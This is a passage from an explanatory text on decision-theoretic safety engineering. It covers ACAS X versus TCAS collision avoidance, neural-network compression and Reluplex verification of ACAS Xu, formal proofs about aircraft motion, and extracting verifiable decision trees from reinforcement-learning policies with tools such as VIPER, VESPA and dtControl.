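People may disagree about the losses even when they agree on the probabilities. Heckerman and Nathwani describe a patient who has a 90% chance of mononucleosis and a 10% chance of Hodgkin's disease. Waiting could be fatal, but treatment for Hodgkin's disease may cause sterility and other cancers. They argue that the choice should depend on the patient's preferences, although their own study used Nathwani's. *Two Dimension Threshold Model for Medical Decision Making* suggests estimating most of the numbers once for all patients, since a doctor cannot estimate them all for each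 patient. The doctor would then assess only the probability of disease and how much the patient would value a cure.

The people who would pay for a needless plant shutdown are often not the people an explosion would injure, and decision theory cannot settle how to weigh one group's losses against another's. It also cannot convert every loss into money by simple multiplication. For example, someone who would accept $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not agree to certain death for $10 million.

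Disputes over the losses remain even when the model leaves them out. If a plant shuts down only when the probability of failure exceeds 10%, its owners are treating a missed failure as nine times as bad as a needless shutdown, whether or not anyone chose that ratio. Writing the ratio down lets workers, neighbours and regulators challenge it. Sensitivity analysis can then show whether their disagreement would change the decision.

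### When the model is wrong

A decision model that leaves out an important possibility can recommend a disastrous action, however precise its calculations. For example, a program that includes only three faults has to divide 100% of the probability among them, even if the real fault is a fourth. One partial remedy is to add an "other causes" category, like the extra root disorder in the apple-tree diagram. Strange readings can then raise the probability of an unknown fault, and the operator can respond by shutting down or calling for help. But somebody still has to estimate how likely unknown faults are and how much harm they might do.

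The probabilities can also contain ordinary mistakes. While revising Pathfinder 2, its developers changed some probabilities from zero to small positive values, so they also had to fill in other probabilities that depended on those. They missed several despite their checks. The simpler version did clearly better in three cases, and Heckerman and Nathwani traced one of them to such an error. They could find it because each number in the network had a name and a stated meaning.

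A readable model is easier to repair, but an error in it can still cause an accident before anyone finds it. For a vessel that can explode, engineers can keep a separate shutdown that triggers at a fixed temperature, regardless of the expected losses. This will sometimes stop the plant when the model would correctly have kept it running, and the owners have to accept that loss in exchange for protection against a wrong model.

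## Aircraft collision avoidance as a decision problem

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. When that fails, the last safeguard is an onboard computer that advises the pilots to climb or descend. A late warning can be useless, but needless warnings disrupt traffic and make pilots distrust the system. Engineers first wrote the computer's logic as a large set of rules and later replaced the rules with a decision model, so the two approaches can be compared on the same task.

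### TCAS: rules written by hand

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is mandatory on large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began the programme in the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, outline its logic:

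1. Extend both flight paths in straight lines, and estimate when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be.
2. If both numbers are small, issue an alert.
3. Simulate a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds after 5 seconds with an acceleration of a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity). Choose the direction that gives more separation.
4. In that direction, choose the lowest vertical speed that gives enough separation.

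Real aircraft turn and level off, sensors are noisy, and pilots respond late or not at all. The developers added many rules to allow for this, which made the system hard to change. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) report in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that nobody could explain why some of the rules were there anymore, and that correcting one part had unexpected effects on others. Version 7.1 made only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

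One of those changes followed a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. TCAS kept instructing the second crew to descend, although reversing that instruction would have prevented the collision. The developers later added a rule for this situation, but Kochenderfer and colleagues argue that making the logic robust in general requires a different design.

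### ACAS X: states, actions and costs

The FAA began formal research on a successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), in 2009. Its developers specify how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad each outcome is, rather than writing rules for when to alert. From these specifications, a computer calculates the best advisory for every situation in advance and stores the results in a table.

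*Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems* (Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2011) describes a simplified version of the problem. The state has seven variables, four of which describe the vertical situation: the height difference, the vertical speed of each of the two aircraft, and a single variable that combines the advisory in force with the time until the pilot acts on it. The other three are the horizontal distance, the relative horizontal speed and its direction.

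The system can say nothing, or advise the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. It can later end an advisory, reverse it, or strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute. Between decisions, both aircraft accelerate at random by small amounts, except that a pilot with an advisory starts to follow it after a delay. The costs fit in a short table:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Conflict: the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically | 1 |
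| Issuing an alert | 0.001 |
| Strengthening an advisory | 0.009 |
| Reversing an advisory | 0.01 |
| Each time step without an alert | −0.0001 |

The computer finds the best policy with the Bellman equation:

Jₖ(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × Jₖ₋₁(s′) ]

Here Jₖ(s) is the lowest expected cost over the next k steps from state s, and C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a in that state. The sum weights the expected cost from each possible next state s′ by the probability of reaching it. The expression in brackets is the action value, the expected cost of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards.

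The computer calculates the costs backward, starting with no steps left, where the cost is 1 in a conflict and 0 otherwise. It then calculates the costs one step earlier, two steps earlier, and so on for 39 steps. This accounts for every possible future without listing them all, because the computer calculates each state's cost using only the costs of the states that can follow it.

The grid had about 213,000 vertical states and 730,000 horizontal ones, so a table of all the combinations would have needed more than a terabyte. Because the advisories affect only vertical motion, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos could solve the two parts separately and combine the solutions in flight, which reduced the storage to about 500 megabytes.

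### Alert now or wait?

Suppose that an alert costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000. If an alert now leaves a collision probability of 0.0005, its expected cost is

1 + 1,000 × 0.0005 = 1.5

If the system waits, there is a 90% chance that the aircraft will no longer be converging, and waiting will have cost nothing. Otherwise the system issues a late alert, which leaves a collision probability of 0.004. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

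0.1 × (1 + 1,000 × 0.004) = 0.5

so waiting is better. But if the late alert leaves a collision probability of 0.02, waiting costs 0.1 × (1 + 20) = 2.1, and the system should alert now. The two choices are equal when the late alert leaves a probability of 0.014.

In the first case, waiting is also slightly safer, since the overall collision probability is 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.0004. Waiting is not safer for every late-alert collision probability up to 0.014, however. If the late alert leaves a probability of 0.01, the overall collision probability is 0.001, twice as high as with an immediate alert. Waiting still has the lower expected cost, at 1.1, because it avoids nine alerts out of ten. If the cost of a collision were set at 2,000, alerting immediately would be better, with an expected cost of 2.0 instead of 2.1.

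ACAS X often waits in this way when the other aircraft, called the intruder, is at nearly the same height, because a few seconds may show which aircraft will end up higher. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos report that this surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years, since TCAS does not wait like this.

### Simulated results against TCAS

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos ran both systems on a million simulated encounters, most of them nearly head-on:

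| | TCAS | Decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 101 | 2 |
| Alerts | 994,640 | 540,113 |
| Strengthened advisories | 45,969 | 39,549 |
| Reversed advisories | 193,582 | 1,242 |

In one encounter, TCAS advised a climb after 4 seconds, reversed it to a descent 9 seconds later and then strengthened the descent, but the aircraft still passed within 44 feet vertically. The decision model waited 17 seconds and then advised a descent, which had the lowest expected cost at 0.00928, compared with 0.00972 for no advisory and 0.0113 for a climb. When the intruder began to descend faster, the model reversed its advisory, and the aircraft passed 595 feet apart vertically.

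The fall in alerts came largely from representing uncertainty. Another version used a single estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, instead of a probability distribution. It had only one conflict but issued 939,745 alerts.

The test favoured the decision model because the simulated aircraft moved according to the same assumptions the computer had used to calculate the policy. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos write that more realistic encounters are needed to measure how well the model would perform in practice.

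Later studies used encounter models based on radar data. They report a risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In the 2012 comparison by Kochenderfer and colleagues, the ratio was 4.8% for ACAS X and 9.0% for TCAS, and ACAS X issued 40% fewer alerts. In the 2013 study by Holland and colleagues, the ratio was 1.5% for ACAS X and 3.6% for TCAS, and ACAS X issued at least 50% fewer alerts. The TCAS ratios differ widely between the two studies, so the numbers are meaningful only as comparisons within each study. The advantage of ACAS X in both studies is also much smaller than the factor of 50 in the first simulation.

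### Compressing the ACAS Xu table into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. Its horizontal logic has five actions: a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. With seven state variables, the full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning out the grid reduced the table to 120 million states and 600 million scores, which still required more than 2 gigabytes.

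Ordinary modern hardware can easily store a table of that size, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, wanted the system to run on existing equipment and considered anything under 120 megabytes small enough. They trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. This reverses rule extraction, because the network is now the copy, but the question is still how closely the copy matches the original.

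The network had about 600,000 weights and biases and took up 2.4 megabytes. Its typical error in the scores was 0.923, compared with 17.9 for a weighted sum of the inputs. Its advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of states, while the advisories from decision trees of up to 100 megabytes differed in more than 6%.

The scores of the best and second-best actions are often close, so a tiny numerical error can change the advisory. A network trained only to minimise squared error matched the table's turning advisories 72% to 74% of the time. Julian and colleagues therefore penalised errors more heavily when they made the best action look worse or another action look better, which raised the share to between 90% and 94%. The network still gave a different answer in 6% to 10% of the states where the table advises a turn, much more than the overall 2%.

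In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network nevertheless had fewer near collisions than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.55. Julian and colleagues attribute this to the network's smoother behaviour between grid points, where the table uses the nearest point. But the network took 50 times as long to compute an answer, too slow for a system that may have to track 30 intruders and produce new advice every second.

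They replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each had about 11,000 parameters, and only one had to run for any given state, which made the system slightly faster than the table. The first set had 25% more near collisions than the table, which the researchers had meanwhile revised. They traced the problem to two causes:

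- One penalty in the table created an abrupt step in the scores, which small networks reproduce badly. The researchers removed it before training and added it to the network's output afterwards.
- ACAS Xu adjusts the scores in flight, for example to prevent it from ending a strong turn too early. The networks had learned to exaggerate the gap between the best action and the others, so these adjustments no longer changed the advice as intended. Taking the adjustments into account during training largely fixed this.

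After both changes, there were 1.451 near collisions per 10,000 encounters with the networks and 1.472 with the table, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The networks reversed their advice in 3.1% of encounters, compared with 2.7% for the table.

### What Reluplex proved about the networks

Even 10 million simulations leave some inputs untested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for proving properties of networks with ReLU units and tested it on a version of the 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden units each.

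If each ReLU unit were fixed as either passing on its input or outputting 0, the network would reduce to linear equations, and linear programming could answer the question. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these states, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by letting units temporarily violate the ReLU rule and correcting them one at a time.

Suppose a network has an input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), whose outputs it adds together. An engineer asks whether the result can be at least 0.5. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the result to 0.5. It then raises the first unit's output to 0.5 to make the sum correct. That unit's input is still 0, which breaks the ReLU rule, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, which makes x equal to 0.5. All the values are now consistent, so the answer is yes. Reluplex considers a unit's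 two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail.

To prove a safety property, engineers ask for an input that violates it, and Reluplex has to show that there is none. These are seven of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues tested:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is straight ahead, the network never answers "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for 42 networks |
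| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" keeps a good score | Proved for 41 networks, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the answer is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer in time for the 1 network tested |
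| With a large vertical separation after "weak left", the answer is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for the 1 network tested |

The researchers proved the other three for one network each. The 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The last failure was a real fault. After about 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a problem also seen in simulations, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

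The program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so its results are not quite mathematical proofs. Katz and colleagues measured the rounding errors and corrected for them, but acknowledged that this does not guarantee a correct answer. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

Reluplex can prove that a network outputs "strong right", but it cannot prove that a strong right turn avoids the other aircraft, because that proof requires a model of how the aircraft move.

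### Proofs about the aircraft's motion

Such a model has to combine discrete decisions with continuous movement. Mathematicians call it a hybrid system, a term unrelated to symbolic-neural hybrids. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues used one to check the vertical advisories of ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, as part of its development (*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

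For each advisory, they calculated a safe region: the positions and speeds from which following it always avoids a conflict. Suppose that an aircraft in level flight is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. At a quarter of g, about 8 feet per second squared, it reaches that speed in roughly 3 seconds. Its height gain t seconds after the pilot responds is then

25t − 25² / (2 × 8.05) = 25t − 39 feet

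When a level intruder at the same height will be within 500 feet horizontally in 10 seconds, the advisory is safe only if the pilot gains at least 100 feet by then. A pilot who responds immediately will gain 211 feet, but one who takes 5 seconds to respond will gain only 86.

Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that no conflict will occur as long as each advisory comes from its safe region. The result covers every way a pilot can comply, including climbing harder than advised. The proof uses symbols instead of fixed numbers for quantities such as acceleration and delay, so it still holds when the developers change the table.

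They then compared the safe regions with the advice at 648,591,384,375 points in the ACAS X table. With a 3-second delay, 2.3% of the points were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but another advisory was. At the remaining 97.7%, either the table's advice was provably safe or no advisory was.

In one counterexample, the intruder was 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet higher, descending at 50 feet per second while the ACAS X aircraft climbed at the same rate. If both had continued, they would have reached the same height after 12 seconds, about 10 seconds before they met horizontally. But the table advised the pilot not to climb. The aircraft would then have risen only another 155 feet while levelling off, while the intruder descended about 1,110 feet, and they would have met 67 feet apart. A major cause was a poor estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the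 developers began improving.

Many counterexamples were less serious because ACAS X would have corrected its advice in time. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, therefore also proved which advisories a later advisory could still make safe. Under this more lenient test, the number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply pilots were assumed to respond. In one remaining counterexample, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advisory was to maintain the descent, and even the strongest later advisory to descend would have been too weak. An immediate climb would have avoided the conflict.

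The theorem is proved, but the comparison with the table is only a very thorough test. It covers the grid points but not the situations between them, where ACAS X combines the scores of neighbouring points. It also assumes that both aircraft's positions are known exactly and that the intruder flies in a straight line, and it leaves out adjustments made in flight.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) drop the straight-line assumption. They model the encounter as a game in which the intruder may accelerate in the worst possible way within set limits. They prove that, under certain conditions, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids a conflict. This guarantee is weaker in this respect than the earlier one, which covered every way of following the advice. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the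 earlier theorem as a test case for carrying a proof over when engineers rewrite a model.

### Reviewing the model instead of the table

A person cannot read all 648 billion table entries. In their 2010 report, Kochenderfer and colleagues anticipated that engineers might not be able to understand the finished logic directly. They argued that reviewers could still check the models, which come from flight data, and the method that turns them into advice.

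Odd behaviour in the system can be traced to the assumptions in its model. A simplified version of ACAS X never issued its first alert less than 5 seconds before a potential collision, because its model assumed that pilots always take exactly 5 seconds to respond, so a later alert could not help. If the model allows for faster responses, the system also issues later alerts. Reviewers who consider the original behaviour dangerous therefore know which assumption to challenge.

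The costs are equally open to criticism. During 15 months of tuning, experts reviewed nine versions of ACAS X. The first three issued fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more disruptive alerts, which make pilots climb or descend. The developers raised the general cost of alerts and added a cost for advice that differed sharply from the aircraft's current vertical speed. The ninth version issued 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS. Nobody had to write a rule for each situation, but each change still required a new round of simulations because it is hard to predict how a cost will affect billions of entries.

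A review can also miss what the model leaves out. The 2012 version issued 10,363 alerts in simulated approaches to parallel runways, while TCAS issued 7,580. The model did not account for aircraft flying close together on purpose, as they do on these approaches. Simulations revealed this problem, just as the comparison with the safe regions revealed the bad advice not to climb. For a safety-related system, reviewing the costs and assumptions is therefore useful alongside testing the finished table, but cannot replace it.

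### Standards and current use

ACAS X has several versions. ACAS Xa is the successor to TCAS for large aircraft, ACAS Xo adds logic for procedures such as parallel approaches, and ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft. The developers also planned ACAS Xp for small aircraft and helicopters. The standards bodies RTCA, in the United States, and EUROCAE, in Europe, first published standards for Xa and Xo in 2018 and for Xu in 2020. EUROCAE (2023) announced a detailed description of the ACAS X algorithms, which manufacturers can implement in their own software.

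The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed admitting ACAS Xa to European airspace in *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2023-04* (2023) and *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024). The resulting law took effect on 10 March 2025. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, aircraft that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes at take-off or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers must have either ACAS Xa or ACAS II version 7.1, the standard that current TCAS equipment meets. Airlines can keep TCAS, but FlightGlobal also reports that plans to let aircraft fly closer together depend on ACAS Xa, because TCAS would then issue too many unnecessary alerts.

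## Turning a learned policy into a decision tree that can be verified

The ACAS Xu networks copy a table that a computer calculated from a model. Many machines have no such table, so engineers train the network by reinforcement learning instead. The network controls a simulated machine and receives a reward or penalty after each step, and training adjusts its weights to increase the reward. This can produce a very good policy that nobody can read. Reluplex and similar methods can prove what such a network will output in a given situation, but an accident usually develops over many steps.

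Engineers can instead convert the network into a decision tree and let the tree control the machine. A tree divides the possible states into regions and assigns one action to each, so a program can much more easily calculate where the actions lead.

### Why copying the network's own runs is not enough

The obvious method is to record the states the network encounters and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to them. Suppose the network steers a car and always keeps it within 10 cm of the centre of its lane. The tree copies the network imperfectly, so the car will eventually drift further, perhaps to 50 cm, where the training data has no examples of how to steer. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a copying error, the probability of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

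*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) explains how one mistake leads to others in this way, and proposes DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner, here the tree, controls the machine, and an expert, here the network, supplies the right action for each state the tree reaches. If the tree lets a car drift 50 cm off centre, that state is added to the training data. TREPAN also generates extra cases, but it draws them from the distribution of the original data, regardless of where the tree's own actions would lead.

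DAgger's weakness is that it counts all disagreements with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) gives the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff, where a small steering error is fatal even though it would do almost no harm on an open road.

### How VIPER builds a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added the cost of mistakes to DAgger. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeats the first four of these steps for a fixed number of rounds:

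1. Run the current policy several times and record the states it reaches. In the first round this policy is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Query the network for its action in each of these states, and add the results to those from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state a weight that reflects how much a mistake there could cost.
4. Draw a new training set from the whole collection, choosing states in proportion to their weights, and fit a new tree to it.
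5. After the last round, test all the trees and keep the best.

The weight of a state s is

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Here Q(s, a) is the action value, expressed as a reward, so higher is better. V(s) is the expected reward if the network makes every decision. Suppose that on the open road the best steering action is worth 100 and the worst 99, while at the cliff edge the best is worth 100 and the worst 0. The weights are 1 and 100, so if both states are equally common in the collection, the cliff edge appears 100 times as often in the new training set. A small tree trained on this set will then use its few questions mainly for states where the choice of action makes a large difference to the reward.

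Bastani and colleagues use an imaginary corridor to show that a plain count of disagreements with the network can be misleading. The largest reward is down a side turning near the left end, and a slightly smaller one is at the right end. The network goes left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the network only at the turning, but it earns nothing because it misses the reward there. Choosing by fidelity would still select it over a policy that always goes right, which disagrees with the network almost everywhere but earns nearly the maximum.

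The weights depend on the network's estimates, which can be wrong. If training never included a burst tyre, the network may assign similar values to every action after one, and VIPER will give that state a low weight. If a network outputs only the probability of choosing each action, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities. These show how much more likely the network is to choose one action than another, which may be a poor guide to how much harm the alternative would do. The paper's theorem about the weighted version of DAgger does not apply to trees, because the proof requires the training error to be convex and a tree's is not.

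In 2018 tests, VIPER's weighting made the trees much smaller. To get a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. The network played from the screen image, but the trees used seven measurements, such as the ball's position and speed. For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes collected 96% of the network's reward. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reported that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

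### Verifying a braking rule

Suppose that a vehicle is driving at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller checks the distance every 0.5 seconds. The stopping distance is

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m

An obvious controller is a tree with one question, which brakes if the distance is 40 m or less and otherwise carries on. If a check gives 40.1 m, the vehicle covers another 10 m before the next check and starts to brake at 30.1 m. It needs 40 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s.

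A threshold of 50 m is safe under these assumptions. If a check gives more than 50 m, the next one will give more than 40 m, which still leaves room to stop. Once the distance is 50 m or less it can only shrink, so the tree keeps braking. This argument covers every approach in which the first check takes place more than 40 m from the obstacle. In general, the threshold has to be at least

v² / (2a) + v × t

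where v is the speed, a the deceleration and t the time between checks.

A verification program can reach the same result by tracking whole sets of states, a method called reachability analysis. If the vehicle starts anywhere between 100 and 110 m away, it is between 50 and 60 m away after five checks without braking. The program splits this interval at the tree's threshold. At exactly 50 m, the vehicle brakes and stops with 10 m to spare. From anywhere above 50 m, it carries on to a point between 40 and 50 m and brakes in time. These few steps cover infinitely many starting distances. With the 40 m threshold, the same calculation shows that the vehicle crashes from every starting distance in this range except 100 and 110 m, because from those two it is exactly 40 m away at one of its checks.

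A tree with the fault could still have high fidelity. Suppose a network brakes at 50 m and a tree copied from it brakes at 40 m. On an approach with the first check at 495 m, the network starts braking at the 46th check, at 45 m. The tree matches the network at the first 45 checks but not at the 46th, so its fidelity up to that point is 98%, but the vehicle it controls crashes.

### What Bastani and colleagues proved

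Bastani and colleagues checked a decision tree that plays a simplified Pong, in which a ball bounces off three walls and a paddle has to keep it from passing the fourth side. The tree, extracted by VIPER, had 31 nodes and played perfectly in tests. The researchers wrote the ball's movement and the tree's decisions as linear conditions and used a program called Z3 to search for a way to lose. They only had to show that every ball falling from the upper half returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then applies again.

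Z3 found a ball position near the edge of the screen that made the paddle move back and forth and miss. The original network did not lose from that position, so the conversion had introduced the fault. The researchers could not rule out other faults in the network, however. They repaired the tree's failure in two ways, by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, or by lengthening the paddle slightly. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

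They also measured how far an input can change before a Pong policy changes its action. This took just under 3 seconds for each of five states with the 769-node tree. Reluplex, checking a separately trained network, took 12 to 649 seconds for four states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

The third test was cart-pole, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A tree with a single question got a perfect score, and Z3 proved that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. In the standard version of this task, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers 0.2 seconds. The proof also uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion, which is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

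### Using failed proofs to improve a tree

Ten steps turned out to be far too few. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, November 2026) extracted 21 new VIPER trees for cart-pole and tried to verify each for 200 steps, but none passed. For 20 of them, it found starting positions from which the pole fell or the cart left its track.

Average scores did not reveal these failures. König and colleagues selected six trees with nearly perfect scores, three from VIPER and three that a method called SYMPOL had trained directly by reinforcement learning. All six were provably safe for ten steps and none for 200, and for one the proof ended at step 27. The controller earns a point for every step until it fails, so the reward measures safety exactly, but a rare failure barely changes the average over many runs. One of the VIPER trees failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting positions. A test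 with 1,000 runs would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a position. By the rule of three, a 95% chance would require about 25 million runs.

VESPA uses the failed proof to decide what to practise. It works in a loop:

1. Calculate the set of states the tree can reach, step by step, until part of the set is unsafe.
2. Trace that part back through the preceding steps, ten in the case of cart-pole.
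3. Continue training the tree, with half of the practice runs starting from the states found in this way.
4. Verify the new tree, and keep it if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

The second step is necessary because training from the moment of failure would be useless. In the braking example, no action helps a vehicle that is 30 m away and travelling at 20 m/s. Training has to start further back, where braking still works.

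König and colleagues applied this to SYMPOL's trees and compared it with a control version, which ran the same loop but started all its practice runs from ordinary positions. In 48 runs on cart-pole, the average proof grew from 63.8 steps to at least 92.7 with VESPA and at least 85.2 with the control. The control therefore achieved about three quarters of VESPA's improvement, but it needed ten rounds to reach the level that VESPA reached in two. Both final figures are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of VESPA's runs and 26 of the control's. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, probably because the practice runs ended at step 200.

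In the second task, which was easier to verify, a car has to roll back and forth to build up enough momentum to climb out of a valley. None of the original trees provably got the car to the top within 200 steps from every starting position. VESPA produced a tree that did so within five rounds in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 for the control, and the average score rose slightly. These proofs show only that the car reaches its goal and don't cover avoiding hazards on the way.

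A proof can fail even when the tree is safe. The verifier encloses the reachable states in simple shapes that are slightly too large, and the only unsafe states may lie in the excess. Such false alarms were rare in the valley task, where 98.6% of the starting regions that the verifier could not prove safe contained a real failure.

Retraining can also spoil correct decisions. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, therefore change only the decisions that cause the failure. Their method applies to controllers that divide the inputs into a finite number of cells and assign one action to each. In the braking example, it would find that neither action works at 30.1 m, go back one check to 40.1 m, find that braking is safe there, and change the action for that cell only. They repaired unsafe controllers in three simulated tasks. If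 the search tries every action, it is guaranteed to find a repair that the verifier can confirm, if one exists.

### dtControl: trees from computed controllers

Engineers who have a complete model may not need a network, because a program can compute the best action for every state, as it did for ACAS X. The resulting table may have millions of rows, and the tool dtControl converts such tables into decision trees. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) let engineers guide the conversion by suggesting questions for the tree based on their knowledge of the system, which made the trees smaller and easier to explain.

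These tools traditionally reproduced every decision in the table, because a single missing case could make the controller unsafe. But a tree that covers every unusual case can be too large to understand. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, let the user give up a small, stated amount of performance in exchange for a smaller tree. The requirement is

|value of the tree − value of the best controller| ≤ ε

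where both values are measured from the system's initial state. The value might be the probability of reaching a goal without an accident.

The program first computes the best controller. It then discards states where the choice of action does not matter, such as those the controller never reaches or those where every action leads to the same result. It builds a decision tree from the remaining states and tries removing questions one at a time, recalculating the exact value in the model after each removal. If the loss exceeds ε, it restores the question.

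Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a hillside to reach a place that needs repair. Whichever way it moves, it has a 10% chance of sliding south, possibly into an obstacle. A tree that reproduces the whole table has 33 nodes. Leaving out the irrelevant states reduces this to 21 without any loss. With ε = 0.001, the tree has five nodes, and its policy is to go up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down.

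The researchers tested the tool on 38 standard problems. With ε = 0.01, the smallest tree it found had at most 15 nodes for 30 of the problems, including 18 where it had a single node. A single node means always taking one particular action if it is available and otherwise choosing at random. For one problem, in which computer processes share a resource, the earlier version of the tool needed 171,373 nodes because it did not detect that almost any choice would eventually succeed.

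For a safety-related system, the allowed loss has to be small compared with the risk. If the best controller causes an accident in one mission in a million, ε = 0.001 permits a tree that causes about 1,000 accidents in a million missions. The discarded states are also a concern because the tree's action in them is arbitrary. The best controller may never reach them in the model, but a gust of wind could put the real robot in one.

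### Size, performance and readability

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, studied the effect of shrinking decision trees copied from neural networks. They converted ten trained networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. On most tasks, the trees performed about as well as the networks. On a lunar landing task, one tree did much better, scoring 233 to the network's 149. But on two simulated walking and running robots, the trees collected only 46% and 56% of the networks' rewards.

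They then pruned the trees in three ways. The first limits the depth of the tree. The second stops asking questions where nearly all the training examples have the same action. The third, called DACP, runs the tree, counts how often each node comes into use, and removes the least used ones as long as the average reward stays above a limit. DACP gave the best results on most tasks. These are some of its steps on a version of the lunar lander with continuous engine control:

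| Leaves | Average reward | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | ± 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | ± 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 116, so a smaller tree is not always worse. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove branches that fit chance patterns in the training data. However, the spread between runs is so wide that small differences in the table mean little.

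Like the filters that delete rarely used rules, DACP can remove branches that matter in an emergency. If a branch handles a situation that arises in one run in 10,000, removing it lowers the average reward by only 0.01%, even if every such run loses its whole reward. DACP's limit would not detect this loss. dtControl calculates the value in a model, so it includes rare events with their correct probabilities if the model contains them. Engineers who prune by average reward should verify the tree again after the last cut or mark the emergency branches as permanent.

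The study measured readability by counting leaves and did not test any readers. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that a larger tree with clear questions may be easier to understand than a smaller one with obscure questions. If a tree is too large to read in full, an engineer can still use the whole tree for the proof and read only the branches that lead to dangerous actions.

### Three separate guarantees

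A statement such as "we verified the policy" can refer to three different things:

1. The tree copies the network.
2. The tree is safe in the model.
3. The model matches the world.

As with extracted rules, the first guarantee matters only if the network stays in control, so a tree that controls the machine itself needs only the other two.

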